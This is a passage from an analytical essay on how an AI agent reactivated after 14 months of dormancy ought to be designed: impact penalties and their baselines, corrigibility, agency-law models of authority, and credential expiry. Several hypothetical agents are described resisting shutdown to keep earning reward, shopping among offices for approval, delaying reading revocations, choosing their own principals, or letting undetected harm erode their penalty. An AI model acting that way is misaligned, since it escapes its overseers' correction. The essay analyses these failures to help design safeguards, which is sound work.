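Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but people want only the first. According to Lindner and colleagues, the difference is that the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the other task. In their view, existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both. Designers could instead keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, so that it has no reason to put the vase back. But the agent would then keep earning reward after finishing the task, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

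### What a long gap does to the baselines

The experiments start with a newly deployed agent, but a reactivated agent has started twice, at its original installation and at its restart. A baseline that runs from the agent's start could use either. If it used the installation, the agent would compare the present with a hospital that had never had a stockroom agent, and would count every order it had ever placed as a change. It might try to put back whatever it cleared out of the bay 14 months ago.

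Naiff and Goel warn against this kind of reversal. They consider it useful for an agent to undo a temporary change soon afterwards, as when a robot shuts the door behind it on its way to the shop. But undoing a change from long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. A reactivated agent's baseline should therefore start at the restart and take everything that happened earlier as given, including the agent's own actions.

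When an agent restarts, the world in which it was never reactivated is usually the same as the world in which it does nothing. The two diverge as soon as it acts. To keep measuring its impact against the world without the reactivation, the agent has to predict what the staff would have done without it for days or weeks. If it instead measures against doing nothing from the present step, it only has to predict the results of a pause, though it must look further ahead to catch delayed effects.

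The state before dormancy is the easiest baseline to use by accident, because the agent already has it in memory. Software that saves and restores an agent's progress could restore the old baseline too. To prevent this, designers have to make the agent discard that baseline and inspect the stockroom again before it calculates any penalty.

### An illustration with 30 moved shelves

Suppose staff moved 30 shelves while the agent was inactive, to make room for the new pumps. Finishing the old order gives the agent a reward of 5 and requires it to move 3 other shelves. The distance d is the number of shelves that are not in their baseline positions, and the penalty applies once, to the final arrangement. The table gives the agent's total reward for four courses of action. All the numbers are invented.

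| Baseline and λ | Stay still | Finish the order | Put the 30 back | Put the 30 back and finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dormancy, λ = 2 | −60 | −61 | **0** | −1 |
| Before dormancy, λ = 1 | −30 | −28 | 0 | **2** |
| Doing nothing now, λ = 2 | **0** | −1 | −60 | −61 |
| Doing nothing now, λ = 1 | 0 | **2** | −30 | −28 |

With the pre-dormancy baseline and λ at 2, the agent starts with a penalty of 60 for changes it did not make. Putting all 30 shelves back removes that penalty, which is worth 12 times as much as completing the order. A larger λ increases the agent's incentive to move the shelves, so designers who raise it to make the agent more cautious will increase the damage.

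If the baseline is doing nothing now, the penalty no longer includes the 30 shelves already moved. When λ is 2, the penalty for moving 3 shelves is 6, which is more than the order is worth, so the agent stays still. When λ is 1, the penalty is 3 and the agent proceeds.

Designers can use Krakovna and colleagues' definition of interference to check for this problem before a restart. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty counts. If any behaviour then scores better than the default, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the stockroom, an agent using the pre-dormancy baseline would gain 60 by moving the shelves back, even with no reward for the order. With the do-nothing baseline, no behaviour scores better than staying still.

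Offsetting appears if the agent is penalized every day rather than once. Suppose λ is 1 and the baseline is the world in which nobody woke the agent. The agent moves 3 shelves, receives a reward of 5 for the order, and then receives a penalty of 3 for each day the shelves stay there. After two days the penalties exceed the reward, so the agent has a reason to move the shelves back, even if the new delivery is standing on them. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 3 when it moves the shelves and would receive another 3 for returning them, so it leaves them where they are.

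Counting shelves also misses the most harmful thing the agent could do, which is to send the tubing order. That moves no shelves, so its penalty is zero. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. The penalty gives it a reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless. A general impact penalty would also discourage good side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide, even if the plant's agent found a free way to do it.

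A more detailed measure of impact can be worse than a crude one. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. If the AI measures impact by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth counts as a far smaller impact than that shift. Even posting a notice in a stockroom changes many people's days, with consequences nobody could trace. Naiff and Goel conclude that a penalty should count only effects the agent can predict and people care about. The agent therefore still has to learn or infer which effects those are.

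### Setting the strength of the penalty

With the do-nothing baseline, the stockroom agent stays still if λ is above about 1.67 and moves all 3 shelves if λ is below that. No value of λ makes it carefully do part of the job. Lindner and colleagues describe a common way of choosing λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They point out that a single step down can take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

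Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. On that reading, λ should be higher after 14 months of dormancy, because the order is more likely to have become wrong. But this doesn't specify how fast λ should rise. In their experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never went to its goal, because reaching it ended the session and, with it, all the agent's other abilities.

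Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP for current AI agents and let λ change during use. Their penalty replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a set of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple programmed checks. It adds up how much each overseer's score for a proposed action differs from its score for a conservative baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring. After each action, the system updates λ by

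λ_next = λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss can be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 5 percent and η is 0.5. A harmful action raises λ by 0.475, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.025, so the agent needs 19 harmless actions to get back to where it was before a single harmful one.

This works as long as someone or something detects the harm. In an unattended stockroom, an unnoticed mistake might be recorded as a loss of 0. With the same figures, 40 actions without a recorded loss would lower λ from 1 to 0 and remove the penalty, even if some of them had caused harm. The method also controls the average rate of harm over many actions, so the first action after the restart could still be an order that the hospital can't cancel. Designers who use it for a reactivated agent should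 set λ high at the restart and keep it from falling until someone is there to report mistakes.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A do-nothing baseline is a poor guide if doing nothing causes harm. Lindner and colleagues note that a cleaning robot can usually stop safely, but an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Measuring from an earlier moment doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash.

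Anything that needed constant control during the 14 months the agent was dormant either had another controller or has already failed, so the danger comes when the agent takes control again. Suppose a thermostat has been running the stockroom's medicine fridge and switches control to the agent as soon as it detects that the agent is on. If the agent then does nothing, the fridge warms up and the medicines spoil.

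In this case the two do-nothing baselines differ from the first minute. Under one, the comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had woken the agent. The thermostat would have kept the fridge cold, so the spoiled medicines count as the agent's effect. The stepwise baseline assumes the agent is already present, so a warm fridge counts as normal. An agent that used it would not be penalized for letting the medicines spoil but would be penalized for cooling them.

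Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts have designed in advance and know to be safe. For the fridge, the policy could be to keep the temperature within the range printed on the medicines, or to return control to the thermostat. Rosetta's wake-up sequence was a longer policy of this kind. Lindner and colleagues warn that such policies take time to design and are not always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an unsolved problem.

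Krakovna and colleagues argued instead in their 2020 paper that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because its purpose is to separate the effects an agent causes from those it does not. If an unattended fridge would have failed anyway, its failure is not a side effect of the agent. Designers can have both a default baseline and safe behavior by measuring the agent's effects against the world in which nobody woke it, and giving it a separate, prepared policy to follow wherever inaction would be dangerous.

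A prepared policy can also go out of date. For example, "Move every shelving unit to the end of its rail" stops being safe if staff start keeping oxygen cylinders there. A policy for use after a long gap should depend on as few facts about the building as possible, and the agent should check those facts before it moves anything.

### What remains of the old mission

An impact penalty changes how the agent pursues its goal, but not the goal. If R_spec still contains the winter order, the agent will continue its last mission with less impact. It will move 3 shelves where it might have moved 10, and will still send the tubing order whenever the order is worth more than the penalty. The formula doesn't lower the order's value to account for the 14 months that have passed.

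If the designers remove the agent's old order without replacing it, the agent has no reason to act, and with an impact penalty measured against doing nothing, it halts. To make minimal impact a separate default, they have to give the agent a temporary new goal, such as finding out what has changed and reporting it. The agent would then count stock and write drafts to meet that goal, and the penalty would keep it from causing damage along the way.

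The agent's estimates of its own impact may be as outdated as its order. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agents that avoided every side effect had a perfect model of their rooms, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if their agents did nothing. But a reactivated agent has to predict the effects of its actions from what it knew before the gap. It might judge that moving a shelving unit is harmless because the aisle behind it was empty when the agent was last active.

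For this reason, a short list of permitted actions may be more dependable than a calculated penalty. For the stockroom agent, the list could include reading messages, counting stock, saving drafts and posting notices. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules for its Claude models, but it accepts clear rules where errors are severe enough that predictability is critical, or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions could hold in the first hours after a long dormancy.

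Anthropic's warning about unhelpfulness implies that it doesn't equate caution with doing as little as possible. It considers it a failing for a model to complete a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. A model that does only part of a task should say so, even if it doesn't explain why. A model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but need not fix them. A stockroom agent following this guidance would save the draft, report that it had not sent the order, and mention that the tubing on the shelves appeared to be unused.

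The penalty can still help the agent decide what to ask about. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could signal that the designer should give feedback, especially when the task and the penalty conflict. The stockroom agent could calculate a penalty for every action left on its old task list, carry out the ones on its permitted list, and ask the hospital about those with the highest penalties. A stale estimate would then do less harm, because it would affect only the order of the questions.

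An action with a low penalty may still be unauthorised. If the agent copies the wards' patient records to find out which tubing they use, it closes off no options and moves no stock, but the hospital may forbid it. A manager with the right authority can also order the agent to clear the entire stockroom, despite the high penalty. The distance d measures how much the world changes, which is the same whether or not anyone authorised the change.

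## Whether old instructions still bind, and who may renew them

Nobody has revoked the stockroom manager's instruction to restock for the winter. Much of the disagreement over whether the agent should continue or halt is about whether an instruction remains binding until someone revokes it. If it does, the case for continuing is strong. If it weakens when nobody renews it for a long time, the agent should stop and ask.

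*Open Corrigibility Questions* (Harms, 2024) lists a closely related problem as unsolved. A corrigible agent should respect commands its principal gave yesterday or long ago, but if today's principal contradicts them, it should follow the new command. Harms asks why the principal's present commands take priority over past ones.

### Why later commands take priority

Suppose the manager tells the agent on Monday to order blue gloves every month, and on Tuesday to order green ones instead. The agent should order green gloves, but the reason can't be that it should obey only the manager as she is at this instant. The LessWrong post *A structural similarity between two open corrigibility questions* points out that every command takes some time to reach the agent. An agent that followed that rule would therefore never do anything. An agent that obeyed only the manager as she was on Monday would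 ignore Tuesday's correction and every later one, including an order to shut down.

Several other reasons for preferring Tuesday's command seem plausible, but each has a weakness.

- Only the present principal exists. If that settled the matter, the winter order would have no force at all, because the manager of 14 months ago doesn't exist either. The argument also depends on a disputed theory of time, which seems a lot to settle before buying gloves.
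- The later principal knows more. This is usually true, but people forget things, and a manager back from a long holiday may know less about the stock than when she left. Next year's manager may know more still, yet the agent shouldn't refuse today's request for that reason.
- On Tuesday the manager can know what she said on Monday, whereas on Monday she could not know what she would say on Tuesday. This makes it likely that she meant the second command to replace the first. But the agent should order green gloves even if she had forgotten the first command.
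- Only the present principal can answer questions and correct mistakes. A note from the past can't deal with a question its writer didn't foresee, and it can't reliably confirm who wrote it.

The last reason is the most useful for a reactivated agent. It explains why a correction should override an earlier command, but not why the agent should still follow that command when nobody corrects it.

It also rules out some ways of combining commands from different dates. Suppose the agent gave every command equal weight, and the manager had asked for blue gloves 12 times. She would have to ask for green ones 13 times before the agent changed its order. An agent that always put the earliest command first would never change it. *A structural similarity* also considers an agent that gives priority to commands from 24 hours ago. People could still correct this agent a day late, but a ten-year delay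 would make correction practically impossible. So the principal must remain able to correct the agent, and later commands must override earlier ones soon enough to matter. This requirement gives the present moment no other special authority, and nobody has worked out how long a delay is too long.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes testing whether a language model follows a new directive over earlier instructions that conflict with it. Experimenters would train a model to defer to its principal, give it detailed instructions for dealing with other people, and then issue the conflicting directive, which the model should follow. The paper reports no results for this test, which covers only the case in which a later command exists.

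### When no later command exists

The requirement that people can correct the agent does not cancel the winter order, which is still the last thing the manager said she wanted. Her silence does not tell the agent to drop it. But the requirement does mean that the agent should restore contact before sending the order. If it sends the order while nobody is reading its messages, it disobeys no one, but the manager cannot correct it in time.

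Dormancy works like a long delay in receiving commands. If the manager sent a cancellation in the second month but the agent was not reactivated until the fourteenth, the cancellation takes effect in the fourteenth month at the earliest.

Fourteen months without a cancellation is strong evidence that the hospital still wants the tubing only if staff would probably have cancelled an unwanted order. Suppose that, before considering the silence, the agent puts the chance that the hospital no longer wants the tubing at 40 percent. If the agent had been running, and staff would have cancelled an unwanted order 90 percent of the time, the silence would reduce that chance to about 6 percent. But few people cancel an order with a machine that is switched off. If staff would have done so only 5 percent of the time, the silence reduces the chance only to about 39 percent.

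Even a good estimate of this kind is a guess about what the principal wants, and an agent that acts on such guesses can come to prefer them to correction. This is the problem of fully updated deference. The agent can avoid guessing by asking whether the order still applies. *A structural similarity* notes that an agent that asks this still respects the old command, since otherwise it would have no reason to ask.

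### Old statutes and old authority

Both views of old instructions have parallels in law. A statute doesn't normally lapse because it is old. It stays in force until the legislature repeals it or passes a conflicting law, which normally prevails.

Authority to act for another person is less durable. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US common law of agency. It distinguishes actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, from apparent authority, which depends on what outsiders reasonably believe. Under section 3.09, actual authority ends when the principal and agent agreed it would, or when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action.

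| Event | Statute | An agent's actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Many years pass | Remains in force | Continues, unless the parties agreed an end date or the agent should infer that consent has ended |
| Circumstances change | Remains in force until repeal | Ends if the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer assent |
| Its maker dies or ceases to exist | Remains in force | Generally ends, though for an individual's death only once the agent has notice |
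| A later instruction conflicts with it | The later law prevails | A revocation takes effect once the agent has notice |

The 2006 text does not make the passage of time a separate ground for ending authority. Fourteen months of silence would therefore not automatically end the stockroom agent's authority, but the agent would have to consider the silence along with the other circumstances.

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced by Open Casebook, an agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act, including any circumstances it has notice of. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a duty to interpret instructions as the agent reasonably believes the principal would wish at that time. DeMott, who was the Reporter for the Restatement, calls the agent an extension of the principal, who can send new instructions along the way.

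A human buyer who came back after 14 months and found an unsent order for "the winter" would probably conclude that the manager no longer wanted them to send it without telling anyone. But the buyer might reasonably resume copying the stock records each night, because the purpose of the copies doesn't depend on the season.

Under the rule on notice, an agent formally keeps its authority until it has notice of a revocation. If the hospital sent a revocation in the second month, the agent might keep its authority longer by putting off reading its messages. This is one more reason to make the agent read its messages first.

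Ending the agent's authority doesn't necessarily protect the hospital either. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. DeMott explains that a principal's consent persists once given, and can bind the principal to a deal it would now prefer to avoid. The hospital could therefore still have to pay for a tubing order sent without a valid mandate, although a supplier that had heard nothing for 14 months would have some reason to check.

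### Which model suits a dormant agent

Agency law is the better model for the winter order. A statute can safely last for decades partly because the public can read it and a legislature can repeal it. The winter order sits in the memory of a machine nobody has looked at for 14 months. The manager also gave it to one recipient for one purpose and expected to be there to supervise.

The manager also cannot make her order permanent under agency law. Even if she had written, "Send the tubing order whatever anyone tells you later," she could generally still revoke the agent's authority, because section 3.10 lets a principal do so even when the two of them agreed otherwise. The main exceptions protect someone other than the principal, such as a lender who holds a power as security for a debt.

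The comparison is disputable because these rules assume a human agent with a fair sense of what is reasonable. Under Section 3.09, the agent has to judge when its principal would no longer assent, and an AI agent may do this badly. This also reintroduces the guessing about a principal's wishes that makes corrigibility researchers wary. An agent that decides for itself which of its instructions have lapsed could drop the ones it finds inconvenient.

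Suppose the manager gave the agent two instructions, to order the tubing and never to move a shelving unit while someone is in the aisle. If the agent could infer that either instruction had lapsed, it might conclude that the hospital no longer requires the aisle to be clear. If it treated both like statutes, which bind until repealed, it would keep the aisle safe but would also send the tubing order, even if the hospital no longer needed it.

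One solution is to apply agency law to permissions and the statute model to prohibitions. The permission to order tubing then lapses once the agent should doubt that the hospital still wants it, while the rule about the aisle lasts until someone with authority over it changes it. The agent's judgment that an instruction has lapsed can then only reduce what it may do. An old ban might do some harm by keeping the agent from buying from a supplier that has since fixed its faults. But someone can lift the ban with one message, and until then the hospital only pays a little more.

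### Who may reconfirm the order

The manager gave the instruction on behalf of the hospital, which is the legal principal. Her departure is less drastic than a private employer's death would be, because the hospital still exists and can appoint someone else. Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow the lawful instructions of its principal and of "persons designated by the principal". To renew the order, the agent needs an answer from someone the hospital has designated for this kind of purchase.

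The former manager understands the old order best. She may remember why she chose that tubing and whether she ordered it again elsewhere after the agent went offline. But the hospital no longer authorizes her to spend its money, so the agent can ask her for facts but not for permission. If the agent listened only to her, the hospital would depend on her as Onoda's release depended on his former commander.

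Her successor has a better claim, if the job still includes the authority to place this order. If the hospital has moved large purchases to a central office, the successor can tell the agent which deliveries she prefers, but the central office has to approve the tubing. The agent should therefore look for the person who now has the authority to buy, whose title may differ from the manager's.

A legal successor takes over the hospital's rights and duties, for example after a merger. It may owe the supplier for the gloves even if it has never heard of the agent. But taking over the hospital's debts and property is not the same as asking the agent to buy something. The successor first has to name someone who can instruct the agent, and that person then has to decide about the order.

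The technician has physical control of the server and can therefore switch the agent off, and the agent has little reason to object. That control does not give the technician authority over purchases.

| Who answers | Should the agent stop if told to? | Can this person approve the tubing order? |
|---|---|---|
| Former manager | Yes, until it has asked the hospital | No |
| Her successor | Yes | Only if the post still carries that power |
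| Central purchasing office | Yes | Yes, if it handles such orders |
| Legal successor | Yes, through its staff | Once it has named someone to decide |
| Technician | Yes | No |

Reconfirmation also has to be informed. Section 8.06 of the Restatement offers a useful standard, although it governs consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty. The agent must disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows it or doesn't want to. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act to be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. By that standard, a "yes" from the purchasing office would renew the order only if the office knew that the order was 14 months old, that the gloves had already gone out, and exactly what the agent proposed to send.

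### When several people answer

Harms also asks whether a team can be a principal. This matters in a hospital as soon as two offices reply. *A structural similarity* gives the example of five people who vote in turn on whether an agent should do A or B. The first four choose A and the last chooses B. An agent that treats each vote as a new command does B, though it would have done A if the same people had voted in the opposite order. The post suggests counting all five votes as a single decision, and letting a later command override an earlier one only when the two come from separate decisions.

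The stockroom agent would face this problem if it wrote to three offices and followed the latest reply. An agent with a reason to want a "yes" could also keep asking until someone agreed. If each office independently approved 30 percent of bad orders, at least one of the three would approve a given bad order about 66 percent of the time. The hospital can prevent this by ranking the offices in advance. A refusal should then stand until the same office or a higher one withdraws it.

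### Checking a claim to authority

Anyone can write to the stockroom agent and claim to run the hospital's purchasing department. The law of apparent authority suggests a way to test such claims. An outsider who relies on someone's apparent authority must be able to trace that belief to something the principal did, so the person's own assurance is not enough. The stockroom agent can likewise look for evidence that comes from the hospital, such as an entry in its staff directory, rather than rely on a message that says "I run purchasing now."

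The agent could check a claim in four steps.

1. It looks up the post in the hospital's live directory. A copy from its own memory would still list the former manager.
2. It checks that the post covers the purchase, since the directory may list people who no longer have that power.
3. It sends its question to the address in the directory and ignores the address in the original message.
4. It records the name, the post, the date and the exact decision, so that the next person to review the order can see who made it.

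A digital signature helps with the third step, but it only proves that the sender holds a particular key, and the former manager may still have hers. The agent also needs a current list of the keys the hospital accepts, from a source the sender doesn't control.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the authority of an agent operating inside a person's online account as derived from the account holder, who can revoke it, and limited to what the holder may already do. If the stockroom agent was using the manager's personal account, it had only her permissions. Once the hospital ended those, the agent had no valid authority, even if the ordering system still accepted the login. The next manager would have to grant access from her own account.

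Designers also have to decide where the agent keeps its record of who its principal is. Potham and Harms plan to compare several options, including written instructions at the start of each session, an external memory, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They want to measure how easily people can update each one and how well it resists manipulation. For a reactivated agent, these two aims conflict. The hospital can replace the manager's name in a text file within a minute, but so can anyone else who gets into the server. A name trained into the weights is harder to tamper with, but the hospital might have to retrain the model whenever someone changes jobs.

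### Obeying whoever wakes the agent

Restarting an agent does not make someone its principal, though a simple design might assume so because that person is usually the first one the agent can reach. Suppose the hospital sells the old server without wiping it, and the buyer switches it on. The credential still works, so an agent that obeyed the buyer would spend the hospital's money on the buyer's behalf.

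Refusing the buyer once may not be enough, because the buyer can restore the same backup after every refusal, and the restored agent won't remember the earlier attempts. If a forged message has a 5 percent chance of persuading the agent, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give the buyer about a 92 percent chance of success. Since the agent can't count the attempts, the protection has to come from a system outside the server, such as an ordering system that rejects the old credential until the purchasing office renews it.

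The agent can still accept an order to stop from the server's buyer, because the hospital isn't relying on a machine it has sold. But if the agent ran the ventilation for an operating theatre, it would have to check who was asking before switching anything off, and hand the controls to someone qualified if it could.

### Keeping faith with people who have gone

An agent that accepts no new principal won't obey someone just because they bought its server, but it will also keep serving people who are no longer there. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine a much larger version of this danger in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals and pursue them for millions of years.

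Part of their argument relies on a form of reactivation. Digital error correction can keep a record of someone's values intact, and copies in many places protect it from local accidents, but the systems that act on those values might still drift as they learn. So when a difficult decision arises, the institution can start up a completely reset copy, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. The reset copy still holds the original values because it has had no experience since its creation that could change them. The institution can also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer.

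The copy is valuable in this scheme because it missed everything that happened in between. The same is true of the stockroom agent on a small scale. Nobody has edited its record, so that record is excellent evidence of what the manager said 14 months ago. But if the hospital lets the agent decide what to buy, the hospital gives a departed manager's views priority over those of the people who use the stockroom now.

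Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such stability is feasible, assuming that people could eventually build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals. They warn that an institution with badly chosen or inflexible values could threaten humanity's future, but they also think some stability may be crucial for institutions such as liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

The law lets people have their wishes carried out after they can no longer supervise, but they have to arrange it deliberately. Under section 3.08, a written document can preserve an agent's authority after its principal loses the mental capacity to act. DeMott contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes and serve the best interests of a beneficiary. A trustee, for instance, can hold property for a charity. The winter order contains no such arrangement. A hospital that wants a task to survive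 a long gap can write that into the mandate, and should also name the posts whose holders can change or end the task.

### When no entitled principal remains

Suppose the hospital began to close in the tenth month. Under section 3.07, an agent's authority ends when the organisation it serves ceases to exist or starts a process that will lead to this, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone is probably still in charge of winding up the hospital's affairs and can decide what to do about the gloves and the server. The agent should look for this person before concluding that it has no principal.

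If the stockroom agent finds no one, it can't go on as the hospital's agent. DeMott treats the principal's continuing existence as a condition of the relationship, and cites *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that the backers of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state. They had no principal who could direct them, and the court said they "answer to no one". A stockroom agent that kept buying supplies for a closed hospital would also have no principal to direct it.

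It shouldn't choose a new principal for itself either. If it chose a nearby clinic because the clinic could use the tubing, or the technician because they seem trustworthy, its authority would rest entirely on its own judgement. It can instead leave its report and shut down, as a halted agent does when nobody replies.

The agent may be wrong that everyone has gone. The hospital may only have moved to a new building and changed its addresses, in which case someone can restart the agent, read its report and give it new instructions. If other people's safety depends on the equipment, as with a pump that keeps a basement from flooding, the agent should keep the pump running and alert the emergency services or another public authority. It has no authority to do more than that, and it should hand over the controls as soon as someone responsible arrives.

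## How time limits on an agent's permission work

A hospital can spare its agent some of these judgements by deciding in advance when a permission ends. If the manager had marked the winter order "valid until 31 March", the stockroom agent would not have to work out 14 months later whether anyone still wanted the tubing. But an agent's permission has several parts that run out at different times, so an end date only works if someone attaches it to the right part.

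### What can expire

The credential expires when the ordering system stops accepting it, usually on a date its issuer chose. The task expires when the agent finishes it or when it no longer serves a purpose, as happened to the winter order in spring. An approval is narrower than a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as a user's or reviewer's explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. The hospital's finance office might have approved the tubing at a price the supplier guaranteed for 30 days.

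The facts behind an approval can also change while everything else stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose owner authorised it on certain assumptions about market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent may need lower limits or a person's approval for each trade, even though its model, tools and credential have not changed. Similarly, the new infusion pumps broke the assumptions behind the tubing order.

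Machines normally check an end date only for the credential, so the credential can easily remain valid after the task is over. The stockroom agent's credential has no end date, so the ordering system would accept an order for winter supplies in any month of any year.

An agent's permission can also expire while its work is still needed. Suppose the agent uses a 90-day credential to copy the stock records each night. It normally requests a new credential before the old one expires, but it can't do so while offline. When it restarts, it can't log in, although the hospital still wants the copies. A technician may then issue a new credential so the copying can resume. If the agent uses the same credential to place orders, the technician has also revived the tubing order without knowing it exists. Separate credentials for the two tasks would prevent this.

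Both mismatches are cases of what Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay, in which authority that was once valid becomes "stale, excessive, or ambiguous" as the work goes on. They regard an expiry date on the credential as a partial remedy. If the credential expires mid-task, someone has to authorise the agent again, but nothing makes that person reconstruct what the task was for. They therefore propose that the system also track, among other things, the lifetime of the task, the time of the approval, the last policy check and the number of actions so far.

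Ding and colleagues found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing an agent's permission while it runs, making that permission expire, or auditing whether the agent still had permission when it acted.

### Expiry dates and clocks

The simplest limit is a fixed expiry date. The issuer writes a date into the credential, and the ordering system checks it at every use and refuses the credential once the date has passed. This suits dormant agents because nobody has to reach the agent to end its permission. A 90-day credential still works if the agent returns on day 89, but an agent that returns after 14 months has to ask a person for a new one.

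If the ordering system checks whether a permission has expired, an error in the agent's own clock doesn't matter. But if the end date is stored only in the agent's memory, for example as "valid until 31 March", the agent has to compare it with its own clock. If the restored server's clock starts at a date before then, the agent will treat the permission as current even if it ended a year ago.

A timer that counts only active time causes the same error even if it is accurate. Suppose the agent has permission for 90 days of operation and had used 20 of them before the fault. The timer stopped with the server, so the agent still has 70 days left, however long it was off. A clock that runs fast instead ends the permission early. For the tubing order, that would only mean an unnecessary request, but for an agent that controls a medicine fridge, it could be dangerous.

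### Leases and heartbeats

A lease is a short-term permission that the holder has to keep renewing. The stockroom agent might hold a one-day lease and request another every morning. If no request arrives, the permission ends without anyone having to revoke it. A heartbeat is a signal that one side sends at regular intervals to show that it is still there. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that tying credentials to a heartbeat limits how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller.

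Heartbeats can go in either direction. If the agent sends them, the hospital learns that the agent is running. If the hospital sends them, the agent learns that somebody is still supervising, or at least that a machine in the hospital is still sending signals. The 21-day rule in Galaxy 15's software patch works the second way.

Either mechanism would have ended the stockroom agent's permission within days of the server fault, but both are vulnerable when the agent restarts. Its first act will be to request a new lease, and if the issuing software grants one to any agent with a recognised identity, permission that had lapsed for 14 months will be restored within a second. The issuer therefore needs a separate rule for missed renewals, such as sending the request to a person if the agent has been silent for more than a month. Good performance before the fault shouldn't exempt the agent from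 that rule. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence of competence shows whether an agent is likely to use authority effectively, not whether an old grant should continue. The agent often produces that evidence itself, so relying on it would give the agent partial control over its own privileges.

If the issuer keeps the time, a wrong clock on the agent's server can't extend a lease. But if that clock shows an hour left when the lease is about to expire, the agent may start a job that the ordering system cuts off halfway. If the agent keeps the time with a timer that stops when the server does, the timer doesn't count the time the agent was dormant. An agent that has to stop after 24 hours without a heartbeat, and received its last one two hours before the fault, would still have 22 hours to order tubing when the server restarted.

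Short terms also end permission when the only problem is a network outage. With a one-day lease, a two-day outage stops the nightly copies even though the hospital still wants them.

### Limits on the number of uses

A permission can also end after a certain number of actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) makes the case for this with an analogy to computer processors, which keep local copies of shared memory and have to discard them when the original changes. An agent with a credential is in a similar position, since it goes on using its copy of a permission until it learns that the original has gone. If the credential has a time limit, the number of unauthorised actions it allows can grow in proportion to

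agent's speed × length of the term.

An agent that performs 10 operations a second on a 60-second credential could carry out 600 operations after its owner withdraws permission. If the credential allows only 5 operations before the agent has to check its permission again, it can carry out at most 5, however fast it works. In 120 simulated runs, no agent with a limit on use exceeded the predicted bound. These limits reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120 in one scenario and 184 in another. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* concludes that agents faster than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time.

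A limit on the number of uses doesn't depend on a clock that could be wrong, but for the same reason it doesn't run out while an agent is dormant. The stockroom agent works slowly and was off for 14 months. If its credential had one order left when the server failed, it still has one when it restarts, which is enough to buy the tubing. A dormant agent's credential therefore needs an end date as well as a limit on uses.

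The ordering system should count how many times the agent has used its permission. If the agent keeps the count itself, and the technician restores it from a backup made before the glove order, the count will omit that order and the agent will be able to place one more order than it was allowed.

### Standing delegation

Nobody is present to approve each run of a scheduled agent, and a single long-lived credential gives the agent far more authority than any one run requires. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that splits the agent's permission into two levels.

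1. The owner signs a standing delegation. It names the agent, the most the agent may ever do, how often it runs, and a hard expiry date. The agent cannot act on this document alone.
2. At the start of each run, the system fetches the latest version of the owner's rules for the agent, which Kaul and colleagues call its constitution.
3. The system issues a task delegation for that run only. It has a narrower scope and a short life, and it refers to the exact version of the rules that applies.
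4. Before each action, the system checks the task delegation, the owner's rules, and the terms of the site that will receive the request. The strictest of the three results decides whether the action goes ahead, goes to a person for review, or stops.

If the standing delegation expired during the dormancy, the reactivated agent gets no task delegation and can do nothing. If the standing delegation is still valid, the agent gets a new task delegation at once. This has a clear advantage over an old credential, because any rule the hospital changed in the meantime applies from the first action. But although the permission is new, no person has reconfirmed that the winter order should go ahead. The owner could fix this by adding a rule that sends the first run after a month of inactivity to a person for review, which is a result AgentBound already supports.

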